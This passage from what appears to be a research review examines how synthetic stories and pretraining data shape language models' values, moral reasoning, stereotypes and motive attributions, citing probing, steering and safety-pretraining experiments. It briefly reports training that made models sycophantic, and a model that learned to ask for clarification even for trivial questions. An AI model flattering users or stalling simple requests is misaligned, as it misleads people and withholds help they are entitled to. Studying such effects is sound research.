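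The tests also mostly measure whether a model avoids harm rather than its picture of a good person. Tice and colleagues did give their base models a personality test and found little difference between them on broad traits such as agreeableness and openness. The training documents had a large effect on the models' choices about AI safety, but apparently not on their general character.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) come closest to a wider measure of values in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted moral reflections, averaging 53 tokens, into about 10% of the documents in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. Each reflection comments in the first person on the text before it, following a written set of principles. Some models trained on the reflections from the start, and others only near the end of pretraining. All then had the same post-training, which included more such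 reflections.

The researchers used the models' choices in moral dilemmas to rank 16 values by priority. Models that trained on the reflections from the start put truthfulness and justice first. The others, including those that trained on the reflections only near the end, favoured learning and creativity. This is good evidence that moral commentary scattered through pretraining can change a finished assistant's priorities, but we can learn little from a ranking about how many kinds of good conduct a model can recognise.

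Another team found that synthetic documents about a good AI can become formulaic. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of desirable traits. In many of the early documents, a character criticised Gemini for an action, then suddenly realised that Gemini had been right. This plot is close to a morality tale in which the reward is other people's approval. The team called it a "conversion arc" and told the model writing the documents to avoid it.

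The team also saw a model learn a bad habit from examples that were each reasonable. The team wrote so many conversations in which the assistant asks for clarification of a vague request that the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Google DeepMind explains that a model trained on too many examples of a response being used appropriately may learn to give that response in every situation.

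Such habits don't always affect safety scores. In another experiment, the team removed conversations in which the assistant began by validating the user's feelings. The share of the model's answers that began this way fell from 26% to 20%. The team had suspected that these openings led the model to confirm users' delusions, but its score on a test for this hardly changed.

These findings about habits are the most direct support here for the worry about morality tales. They come from chat examples in post-training, where a pattern probably has more influence than it would in a huge pretraining corpus. But the worry depends on the same mechanism, since each tale may be a fair example of kindness while the collection misrepresents how often kindness is dramatic or rewarded.

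## Which characters models learn from and whether flawed ones help

The people in morality tales have jobs, children and rent to pay, so it isn't obvious that an AI assistant would take on their traits. *Story Imprinting* tested this with two finished assistants, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6. It trained them further on synthetic stories about people and observed them in ordinary chat. In each story, one person asks another for help. One prompt produced the dialogue and a second added the narration, so the researchers could keep the dialogue fixed and change only how the narrator describes the characters.

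The project showed that a small share of stories can shift an assistant's conduct. It also tested whether traits can transfer even when no character mentions them, and which characters have the most influence.

### Preferences shown only through body language

In one experiment, the helper in each story either gives advice on spreadsheets or comforts someone after a loss, such as the death of a pet. The advice is always good. In one set of 4,000 stories, the narration suggests that helpers enjoy spreadsheets and find emotional support a strain. A second set reverses this, and a third is neutral. For example, a reluctant helper's fingers might stop above the keyboard before he gives a clear and correct answer. The researchers removed any story if either of two other models found a stated preference in the narration.

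They then had Kimi-K2.6 choose between pairs of tasks. The table gives the average probability of each choice.

| Training stories | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic puzzles over comforting books or films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helpers enjoy spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helpers dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The stories didn't cover logic puzzles, so the model generalized from a character's hands and posture to a broader preference for analytical work. The effect also appeared with other subjects. Kimi-K2.6 chose Latin over botany 81% of the time after stories about helpers who enjoy Latin, and 22% after stories about helpers who dislike it. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, but even the neutral stories moved it well away from spreadsheets, so body language doesn't explain all of its shift.

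Sentimental stories are full of such cues. If nearly every good character helps with shining eyes, a model could learn that decent people enjoy helping, and it would have few examples of people helping reluctantly. The experiment doesn't show this directly, because the researchers asked the assistants about their own preferences, not what they expect of other people.

### Characters who resemble the assistant

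To compare how much different characters influence an assistant, the researchers gave the characters odd habits that it was unlikely to pick up elsewhere. In half of one set of 8,000 stories, a polite, helpful character started talking about bees when told not to do something. In the other half, a dismissive character talked about crows in the same situation. A second set swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn.

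After training, Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When the other character was instead a polite person seeking help, the figures were about 30% for the helpful character's habit and 20% for the help-seeker's. The researchers call this the affinity effect, meaning that an assistant takes on more from characters who resemble it.

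The model had also learned the dismissive character's habit, which became the more common of the two when the researchers told the model to be dismissive. A base model trained on the stories showed a similar pattern. It favoured the helpful character's habit when the prompt described a polite assistant, and the dismissive character's when the prompt described an irritable man called Fred. Training on the stories had apparently linked each habit to a kind of person.

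Whether a character is human seems to matter less. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters didn't have a significantly greater effect than stories about people. This weakens the objection that morality tales won't influence an AI assistant because their characters are human.

The resemblance can also involve things that nobody deliberately trained into the assistant. The researchers wrote 7,216 stories with a blank for the helper's university, which appeared only on objects such as mugs and sweatshirts. They then filled in either an elite university, such as Yale or MIT, or a less prestigious one, such as the University of Northern Iowa. GPT-4.1 showed the elite-university helpers' habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' habit in 21.7%.

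Moral beliefs transferred in a similar way. In another 6,000 stories, some characters argue for putting future generations first and others for putting people alive today first. When the characters from elite universities favoured future generations, so did 54.8% of GPT-4.1's answers to open questions. That share was 21.1% when those characters favoured people alive today, and 27.5% when universities were assigned at random.

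A second test, in which the model chose between invented charities, complicates this result because the stories had a large effect whoever made the arguments. Training on the stories with random universities raised the probability of choosing the charity for future people from 16.3% to 69.2%. When the elite characters favoured the future, the probability was only slightly higher, at 71.8%.

The researchers don't know why elite universities matter. The assistant may resemble people from these universities because it is an expert on many technical subjects, or post-training may have worked better when the model represented the assistant as that kind of person. The model could also be deferring to prestige, but the researchers cite earlier work in which a source's credibility had little effect on what models came to believe.

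### What a corpus of polite helpers might do

A polite, selfless helper shares the assistant's most visible traits, so the affinity effect suggests that such characters would influence it more than most. Along with their politeness, the assistant could pick up their other habits, which in morality tales include giving without regard for their own needs, never refusing a request and drawing a lesson at the end. The manager who laughs at Maria would have little influence, which does no harm, but decent people with rough manners would have little influence too.

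Equal numbers of stories about two kinds of characters wouldn't guarantee them equal influence on a model. If a corpus had as many stories about brusque people who do the right thing as about polite helpers, and the 50 to 10 split held, the assistant would show the polite helpers' habits five times as often. The gap would probably be smaller, because the dismissive characters in the experiment were unhelpful as well as rude.

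Maria has manners like the assistant's, but she serves soup, while the most influential characters in the experiments were knowledgeable advisers. In a morality tale, the character closest to an assistant may be the one who explains the lesson. Models might therefore learn a habit of moralising from these tales more easily than a habit of giving money away. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by giving the two characters different markers, as with the bees and crows.

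Dilution would weaken all these effects. Simple habits survived when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chat data, but transfer in the base model was much weaker with mixtures resembling pretraining data. In a corpus where one page in 2,000 is a synthetic morality tale, the tales would be far more diluted than in a training set made up only of stories.

The affinity effect also concerns how an assistant acts, not how it pictures other people. A model could behave like a selfless waitress and still describe her colleagues accurately. Its picture of other people may depend less on affinity than on whether the good characters in the corpus differ enough from one another. If almost all of them are gentle and generous, the model has few examples from which to learn that goodness, gentleness and generosity are separate traits.

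### Whether a model needs to see bad conduct

Research on toxic text, meaning abusive or hateful language, offers some evidence on contrast. *Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compared 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on differently selected data. Filtering out toxic text reduced the risk of toxic output but lowered scores on standard tests.

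Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suggest that a model may also need toxic text to form a clear concept of toxicity. A model has to represent more concepts than its internal space has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j other than i

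Here v(i) is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. With 12 concepts in four dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more. When Li and colleagues trained tiny models of this size on artificial sequences, rare patterns were more entangled than common ones. Adding examples of the rare patterns lowered their entanglement towards the average of about 0.8.

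Entanglement matters because suppressing one concept also disturbs the concepts that overlap with it. To test this on real text, researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text. They added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive language, in proportions from 0 to 25%, and trained two models for each proportion. Linear probes detected toxicity better in the models with the most 4chan text than in those with none, by roughly one percentage point on average.

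The next table compares how models trained with and without 4chan text respond to prompts about minority groups. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean less toxic output. Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
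| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model worse but made every treatment more effective. With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan text produced less toxic output than the clean model did with strong steering, and it lost less of its general ability to predict text. Strong steering gave the model trained on 4chan text its score of 2.6 but damaged it more than the clean model. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan and became less effective above that.

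Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, instead rewrote unsafe web text while keeping its information. Automatic classifiers rated pages from 0 (safe) to 5. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which also wrote the three million fables, then turned unsafe pages into over 100 billion tokens of cautionary text in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. In one example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.

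The model rewrote the most harmful pages as dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why. It also turned these dialogues into articles with explicit moral lessons, which the researchers call moral education.

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this data. All the models then had the same kind of post-training, including safety examples. This was followed by harmless training in mathematics, which often weakens the effects of safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards. Each of the last three rows adds to the data in the row above.

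| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten unsafe text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text was worse than not filtering at all. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model hadn't seen unsafe patterns and so hadn't learned how to respond to them. They also say moral education brought the largest gain, but in their figures it lowered the rate by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals. Its effect might have been different if they had added it first. Tagging unsafe text, and steering the model's output away from text likely to carry that tag, brought the rate down to about 8%.

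Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) followed up this work in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* with models of the same size, each trained on 600 billion tokens. They added the rewritten and refusal data to the safe text at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. With ordinary text generation, the base models trained on only safe text were the least safe. They also answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for models given the added data from the start.

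Introducing the rewritten text after 20% or 60% of training produced the safest base models. But a later start also means less rewritten text, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. Earlier starts made safe and harmful text easier to separate with linear probes. A model may therefore be able to learn a clear concept of harm from explained examples, without large amounts of raw abuse.

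Sam and colleagues come from the same group as the original project, and no independent replication of either *Safety Pretraining* or the 4chan experiment appears to have been published. Both projects found that removing bad material entirely can backfire. They don't settle whether raw or rewritten material is better, because they used different models and measured different faults. A direct test would train two matching models, one on the original abusive pages and the other on rewrites of those pages.

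Removing material can also help. When Tice and colleagues filtered out most text about AI, their base model chose harmful actions less often. Filtering may work better when it removes descriptions of a role the assistant will play than when it removes knowledge the assistant needs to recognise harm.

None of these projects tested flawed but decent characters. A model learns from a 4chan thread what abuse looks like, but not that a man can delay an apology out of shame and still be honest. It may not learn this from the rewritten pages either, because they consistently use an educational voice to explain why things are wrong. Those pages could help a model understand harm well while adding to the supply of tidy synthetic lessons.

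The work on entanglement suggests a way to test whether flawed characters help. Researchers could train one model on ordinary morality tales and another on the same number of stories in which rude people sometimes do right and polite people sometimes do wrong. They could then measure how much each model's directions for goodness and politeness overlap. If flawed characters help, the second model should show less overlap and be better at recognising a good act by an unpleasant person.

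### How training on one value affects others

Even well-chosen examples can change values they aren't about. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured these side effects for 66 values from Claude's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work. They started with four base models and trained a separate copy on each value. They used example conversations for all 66 values and pairs of better and worse answers for 49 of them.

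They tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. Let a be a model's average support for a value before training on a different one, and b its support afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The side effect is:

- (b − a) / (1 − a) if support rises or stays the same
- (b − a) / a if support falls

For example, if training on warmth raised a model's support for honesty from 0.60 to 0.70, the side effect would be 0.25, because training closed a quarter of the remaining gap. If support instead fell from 0.60 to 0.45, the side effect would be −0.25.

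Training a model on one value often affected others. After Qwen-3-8B was trained on pairs of answers, the average effect on the intended value was 0.33. The average effect on other values, ignoring direction, was 0.18, more than half as large. In the worst case, with an effect of −0.79, training on one value removed most of the model's support for another.

Liu and colleagues found that the similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how training a model on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the internal activity the values produced in a model worked better, and the best methods reached 0.45. The patterns of side effects were also similar across models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.76, so many of these effects seem to be more than quirks of a single model.

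Adding stories about generosity to a model's training data may affect more than its generosity. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic and substantially raised their error rates. Morality tales are full of warmth, so they could have similar side effects, although training a model on stories about warm people is a weaker intervention than training it to give warm replies.

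Narrowness may also have an advantage. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues trained 64 versions of Qwen-3-8B, each on six values. They inserted a reply that violated those values into a conversation and checked whether the model went back to following them. Models tended to hold to their values better when the values had more similar internal representations (a correlation of 0.43). A corpus that keeps repeating a few compatible virtues might therefore produce more stable behavior than one that covers many competing ones. That stability could also make a narrow idea of goodness harder to correct later.

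## Which values models use when they judge everyday conduct

People can agree that an act was wrong but disagree about why. If a man skips his brother's wedding, one guest may call it selfish and another a broken promise. So a model's reasons reveal more about its picture of good conduct than its verdicts do.

### People and models on the same dilemmas

Russo and colleagues compared the reasons that people and models give, using posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users describe something they did and strangers judge whether they were in the wrong, usually giving a reason. In one post, a 20-year-old supervisor files a disciplinary report on her 16-year-old sister, who on her first shift broke a rule she didn't know about.

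Models have trained on a lot of Reddit text, and they tend to favour the narrator. To reduce both problems, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite 22,451 posts from late 2024 as neutral summaries. They kept only the summaries that the model never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 each.

Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had. They matched people well when nearly all the people agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the GPT models, the family closest to people, differed from them by about 34 percentage points in the share of "acceptable" verdicts. On these dilemmas, the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

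To compare the reasons, the researchers used a language model to identify the values in them. It produced 3,783 different phrases, which software and five human reviewers reduced to 60 values. The table shows some of the most common values.

| Value | Share of people's mentions | Share of models' mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 5.5% | 22.3% |
| Care | 3.9% | 12.7% |
| Well-being | 2.2% | 10.9% |
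| Respect | 4.2% | 7.8% |
| Compassion | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Honesty | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Each group's ten most common values | 35.2% | 81.6% |

Nine values are in both top tens, so the models' favourites are ordinary values that they overuse.

Normalised value entropy puts the spread of reasons on a scale from 0 to 1. If value i supplies a share p(i) of the reasons, and there are K possible values, the usual formula is

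H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i) / log₂ K

Normalised entropy is 0 when every reason cites the same value and 1 when all K values are equally common. Suppose there are only four values, and people cite them in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The entropy is 1.85 bits, and dividing by log₂ 4 = 2 gives a normalised entropy of 0.92. A model that cites them in shares of 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% has an entropy of 1.16 bits and a normalised entropy of 0.58.

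Russo and colleagues calculated the entropy for each dilemma and averaged the results. People scored 0.57 and models 0.46. If K is 60, a score of 0.57 corresponds to about ten equally common values, and 0.46 to six or seven. On 300 further dilemmas, people scored 0.55 and models 0.47.

The gap is wider across the whole collection. The published shares imply an overall entropy of 0.90 to 0.97 for people and 0.62 to 0.71 for models, depending on how the remaining share is split among the less common values. Part of the reason may be that 32 replies are too few to show every value people would bring to a dilemma. But the difference also suggests that people change their reasons from one dilemma to the next more than models do.

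The researchers also list the ten values that models neglect most, but this list is hard to reconcile with their other figures. According to the list, people cite inclusivity, the most neglected value, 41% more often than models do, and the rest by smaller margins. Yet the shares above imply that people cite values outside the common nine about three times as often as models do. Four of the ten neglected values are also missing from the published list of 60.

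### Problems with the comparison

The results don't show that a model's range of values is narrower than an individual's, because they compare 32 answers from one model with answers from 32 strangers, who differ in age, upbringing and experience. One person who answered the same question 32 times would probably repeat a few favourite values too. A crowd is still a fair comparison for a popular assistant, because its users might otherwise have asked many different friends.

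The people also replied to the original posts, while the models saw only the summaries. A summary can leave out a detail, such as a guest's habit of turning up late, that would give a model reason to mention punctuality. In a check with 100 participants, readers of the summaries mostly agreed with readers of the originals about the main facts (86 to 92%), but the check didn't cover small details. The prompt also told models to act as an "impartial moral evaluator" and explain themselves concisely, which may encourage them to cite general principles.

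The program that picks out values may work differently on a model's tidy prose than on a sarcastic comment. The phrases it extracted also didn't form clear groups. The first grouping scored 0.09 on a measure where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means well-separated ones, and the final list includes both "welfare" and "well-being". Other groupings would change the figures. But such errors could explain a gap as large as 35% against 82% only if they affected one figure much more than the other.

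The forum is in English and probably reflects Western norms, and its users go there to judge strangers. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have all since been replaced.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison with the models of late 2026, but smaller studies have tested some newer ones. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and seven models judge 500 short scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of human annotators 88 to 89% of the time.

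These three models differed more from people in the reasons they chose for why an everyday act was wrong. Respect made up 25.7% of the models' reasons, compared with 18.4% of people's, and the models chose truthfulness and promise-keeping less often. Harm was the most common reason in both groups, but the models chose it less often than people did (34.7% against 41.3%), so they were not simply favoring the most popular reason.

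In other scenarios, someone is reminded of a duty and offers an excuse. One driver says he doesn't have to pay a toll in cash because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but for different reasons. Two of the three annotators labeled it irrelevant to the duty, while every model labeled it morally wrong. When annotators gave moral principles for cases like these, they chose promise-keeping most often, at 26.9%, and the models chose it much less often. Promises are also among the ordinary obligations that formulaic morality tales leave out, although this study doesn't connect the two.

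The three models resembled one another closely. When two of them explained the same everyday wrong, they shared an average of 69% of all the reasons either gave, compared with 42% for two people. These numbers are rough because there were only five annotators, all with a similar Central European background, and the researchers selected the scenarios.

A different task produced little sign of narrowing. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) used 16 broad values to classify the alternatives that people and models proposed for moral dilemmas. In dilemmas about giving advice, the five most common values accounted for 69% of people's alternatives and 64 to 75% of the six models'. Respect was again more common among the models, at 5 to 11% compared with 1.3% for people. But categories this broad can't show whether rarer values have disappeared.

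*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) supports the idea that models reuse their reasons. It classified models' explanations by stage of moral reasoning and found almost the same mix of stages across six very different dilemmas. Some models also gave explanations at a higher stage than their choices reflected.

Models may also leave out some kinds of reason almost entirely. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 personal questions, such as how to save a marriage after infidelity. An answer got full marks for any mention of religion, including prayer or meditation. In every category, models mentioned religion less often than people would expect, judging by a survey of 1,125 Americans, and they seldom mentioned it on practical matters such as grief and addiction. However, the researchers chose these questions from a pool of 343 because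 they had the largest mismatches, so the results don't show how common the omission is in general.

### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with colleagues, traces moral judgements to a few basic kinds of intuition. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and later versions add liberty. In the United States, liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five about equally.

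Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to read 116 short descriptions of bad or odd behaviour and rate how wrong each act was from 0 to 4. In one description, a teenager laughs at an amputee on the subway. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans from a 2015 study.

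The models ranked the acts in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers train for directly. For instance, an employee who jokes about his company may only be telling the truth.

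The size of such gaps depends on which people the models are compared with. In *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), 1,282 Norwegians filled in a standard questionnaire that scores each foundation from 6 to 36. They averaged about 27 for care and fairness and 20 to 22 for loyalty, authority and sanctity, so putting care and fairness first is normal for some groups of people.

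Models' scores also depend on the language of the questions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave models a similar questionnaire in six languages. Care scored fairly high in most of them, but the same models' scores for the other foundations varied a lot between languages.

*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) found that most versions of two older models, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, instead gave answers closest to those of politically conservative people. The exception was a later GPT-3 version, which OpenAI is believed to have trained on human feedback. Its answers were closest to those of moderate South Koreans, and further from people's overall than the previous version's were. Kirgis found that almost every company's more capable models were also further from the American average than its weaker ones.

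### Moral stereotypes of groups

A model that gives loyalty little weight in its own judgements may still attribute a lot of it to certain groups. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models how Republicans and Democrats would answer questions about morality and policy. They compared the predictions with real survey answers, including moral foundations scores from 919 people. To measure exaggeration, they used the equation

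predicted average = (1 + γ) × group's true average − γ × other group's true average

This version applies to the group with the higher true average. A γ of 0 means the prediction is accurate, and a positive γ means the model exaggerates the difference. If Republicans average 3.5 on loyalty and Democrats average 3.0, a model with a γ of 0.6 would predict 1.6 × 3.5 − 0.6 × 3.0 = 3.8 for Republicans.

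On the moral foundations, γ was positive for five of the six models, including 0.60 for GPT-4 and 0.90 for Qwen2.5-72B, though it varied widely between questions. The models tended to overstate how much Republicans value loyalty and authority, but got care and sanctity about right. On policy questions, every model exaggerated more than people making the same predictions. The data include no human predictions for the moral questions, so the models may be no worse than people on those.

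Together with Kirgis's results, this suggests that models haven't lost the concepts of loyalty and authority. They may treat these values more as signs of belonging to a political group than as part of ordinary decency. The two studies mostly used different models, so this is only a possibility.

The evidence on national groups is less clear. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer moral questionnaires as people from various countries and measured how far their answers were from real people's answers. The choice of model often mattered more than the country. For Moroccans, the average error was 4.20 for a small Mistral model and 0.34 for a large one. The average error across models was higher for Ireland than for Nigeria, so errors weren't always larger for non-Western countries. But these figures measure only the size of the errors, not whether models exaggerate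 national differences.

Stereotypes also appear when models write stories. For *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), 23 models wrote about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave one fact about the main character, such as religion or income, and a situation, such as a job interview. The researchers then checked which other facts the models added.

Researchers looked for pairs of traits that occurred together at least twice as often as expected. If 5% of all main characters worked in finance but 15% of Jewish ones did, that pair would occur three times as often as expected. They found 1,580 such pairs and asked 247 people in the UK to rate how harmful they were. Every model produced between 20 and 45 pairs that the raters considered harmful stereotypes. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with finance, and all of them linked non-binary characters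 with the arts. More capable models did no better. Forbidding stereotypes in the prompt reduced the problem, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters didn't.

The study covers who the characters are, not how well they behave, so it can't show whether models cast some groups as generous strangers and others as grateful recipients. Le Jeune and colleagues have published the stories, and other researchers could check this by recording whether the main character gives or receives help.

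### Where the narrowness might come from

None of these studies traces the narrowness to a source, but synthetic tales from the web are an unlikely cause of what Russo and colleagues found. The forum posts date from July to December 2024, after the GPT models' training data ended. AI text was still fairly rare online in early 2024, so those models probably saw few synthetic tales from the web.

The values don't match the genre very well either. Care and compassion do, but the models favour autonomy most, and tales about people giving away their last few dollars do little to promote it. A heavy emphasis on autonomy and well-being seems more typical of advice columns or counselling sessions.

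A lack of variety in the pretraining data is also a weak explanation, because that data includes a great deal of Reddit, where people give all these other reasons. A base model that continued a thread from the forum might well use a similar range of reasons. If it did, the narrowing would have to come from post-training or from the prompt. The results for GPT-3 suggest that training on human feedback can change a model's moral profile. Kirgis found that models from the same company tend to resemble one another, which would fit a cause in post-training, though he points out that his study can't identify which stage of training is responsible.

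Pretraining data is a more plausible source for the stereotypes in *StereoTales*. A quarter of the harmful stereotypes appeared in at least half of the models, which could happen if different companies used much of the same text. About half of each model's harmful stereotypes appeared in only one or two languages, which suggests that each language's own text also plays a part. Le Jeune and colleagues think shared pretraining data and similar post-training are both likely causes. People wrote down many of these stereotypes long before language models existed, so models could have learned them without synthetic text.

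Shared text might also help explain a finding about Chinese models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten American and ten Chinese models questionnaires that people in both countries had answered, and reported that American values persist in the Chinese models. English web text could have this effect, and so could training on the output of American models, which would pass moral habits from one model to another through synthetic text. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

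Researchers could look for the source of the narrowness by giving the same dilemmas to successive versions of an open model such as OLMo 3, starting with the base model. If value entropy is already low in the base model, they could search its public training data for the cause. If it falls only after preference training, changing the mix of stories in pretraining would probably do little to raise it.

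## How models represent motives and ordinary human behaviour

A model can cite sensible values and still misjudge people. To predict how a neighbour will act, it needs some representation of why people do decent things and when they stop. Researchers have used a story about a whistleblower to study motives, and games about sharing money to study the limits of goodwill. Some have also checked whether a model's flattering answers match its internal activity.

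### Reading and shifting a model's activity

Suppose a model's activity after reading a text consisted of just two numbers. After texts in which someone acts from spite, the numbers average 4 and 1. After texts in which someone acts from duty, they average 0 and 3. A linear probe is a weighted sum that separates the two groups, such as twice the first number minus the second. The spite texts then average 7 and the duty texts −3. A new story that produces 1 and 2 scores 0, which is three tenths of the way from duty to spite.

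Steering changes the model's activity instead of reading it. The two averages differ by 4 and −2. Adding half of that difference to the new story's numbers gives 3 and 1, for a score of 5, which is eight tenths of the way to spite. If the model now also rates the character as more spiteful, it probably uses this direction to form its answer.

Real models use far more numbers (Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 at each layer), and a probe can find a pattern among them that has little influence on the answer. When Wu and Shi steered Gemma 4 12B along a probe's weights, moderate shifts barely changed its ratings, and large ones stopped it from answering with a number. Adding the difference between averages, as in the example, worked much better.

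### Why a doctor reported his colleague

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave five models a story about a hospital doctor who learns that a colleague has billed an insurer for treatment that never took place. The doctor either keeps quiet or tells the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models rated his character and four possible motives (duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague) on a six-point scale. Two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742, had made the same ratings in earlier research.

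The models' ratings mostly matched people's on which choices reflected well on the doctor, but not on his motives. In the smaller group, people rated a doctor who reported no higher on concern for others than one who kept quiet, but 0.66 points higher on the wish to harm. Every model rated the doctor who reported higher on concern for others, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, with no consistent difference in the wish to harm. People also thought a little less of the doctor when they suspected spite, and this link was weaker in four of the five models.

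So people could see the same man as both dutiful and a bit vindictive. Formulaic morality tales leave out this kind of mixture, but Wu and Dreher don't claim to know why the models leave it out too. The possible causes they list include training text, post-training and differences in how models use rating scales.

Wu and Shi gave the story to Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). The table shows how many points the models' ratings of a doctor who reported differed from people's ratings on the six-point scale. Gemma's range for the wish to harm also includes its ratings of the doctor who kept quiet.

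| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | Four Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 0.87 to 1.16 higher | 0.59 to 1.59 higher |
| Self-interest | 0.87 to 1.24 lower | 0.10 to 1.46 lower |
| Wish to harm | 0.47 to 0.97 lower | 0.08 to 1.71 lower |

All five models also rated a doctor who went to a newspaper as more dutiful than people did, by 0.47 to 1.36 points.

A low rating for spite could mean that the story produces little internal signal for spite, or that the signal is strong but the model's answer doesn't reflect it, perhaps because post-training discouraged unkind remarks. To find out which, Wu and Shi wrote short texts about 70 everyday events, such as telling a coach or a landlord about someone's behaviour, with four versions of each event that differed in motive. They trained a probe for each motive on these texts and applied the probes to Gemma's activity just before it gave its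 rating.

They then put the probe's reading and the rating on the same scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposing one. These are the results for a doctor who told the hospital:

| Motive | Internal reading | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

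For the two bad motives, the difference between the columns is within the margin of error, so there was no sign of a hidden suspicion. For the two good motives, the ratings were well above the internal readings. Gemma rated the doctor higher for duty than it rated texts that explicitly said someone had acted from duty. The results were similar when he told the regulator.

When the story said that the doctor wanted to harm his colleague, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, so a failure of the probe alone doesn't explain the weak signal for spite. A sentence that only gave him a reason for resentment raised the reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

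Gemma also rarely mentioned spite in its own words. In the story about the insurance employee whose colleagues misled customers, it almost never did, although a minority of people did. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, Gemma named spite in 55 to 93% of its answers. A sentence of the same length about moving an armchair left the figure at 0 to 7%.

The comparison isn't quite even, because people answered an open question while Gemma completed a single sentence. When the employee went to the regulator, people named an average of 1.6 of the four motives and Gemma only 0.6, so Gemma had fewer chances to mention spite. But when he reported the problem inside the company, both averaged 1.7, and spite still appeared in about 12% of people's answers and none of Gemma's 100.

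The figures for good motives are much less stable, so the low rate for spite is a firmer finding than any single percentage for duty. The irrelevant armchair sentence raised Gemma's mentions of duty from 35% to 72% when the employee reported internally, and cut them from 35% to 9% when he went to the regulator.

These results measure how far models differ from people. They don't measure how often models are wrong, because nobody can say what a fictional employee really wanted, and people may be too suspicious. Still, a model whose explanations include spite only when the story gives a reason for it will leave out a possibility that some people raise even when the story gives none.

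Steering could correct one motive at a time, but no single shift reproduced the combination of motives that people saw. Adding 88% of the difference between spiteful and dutiful texts raised Gemma's average rating for the wish to harm to the human level, but it also increased Gemma's overestimate of concern for others from 0.53 to 0.78 points.

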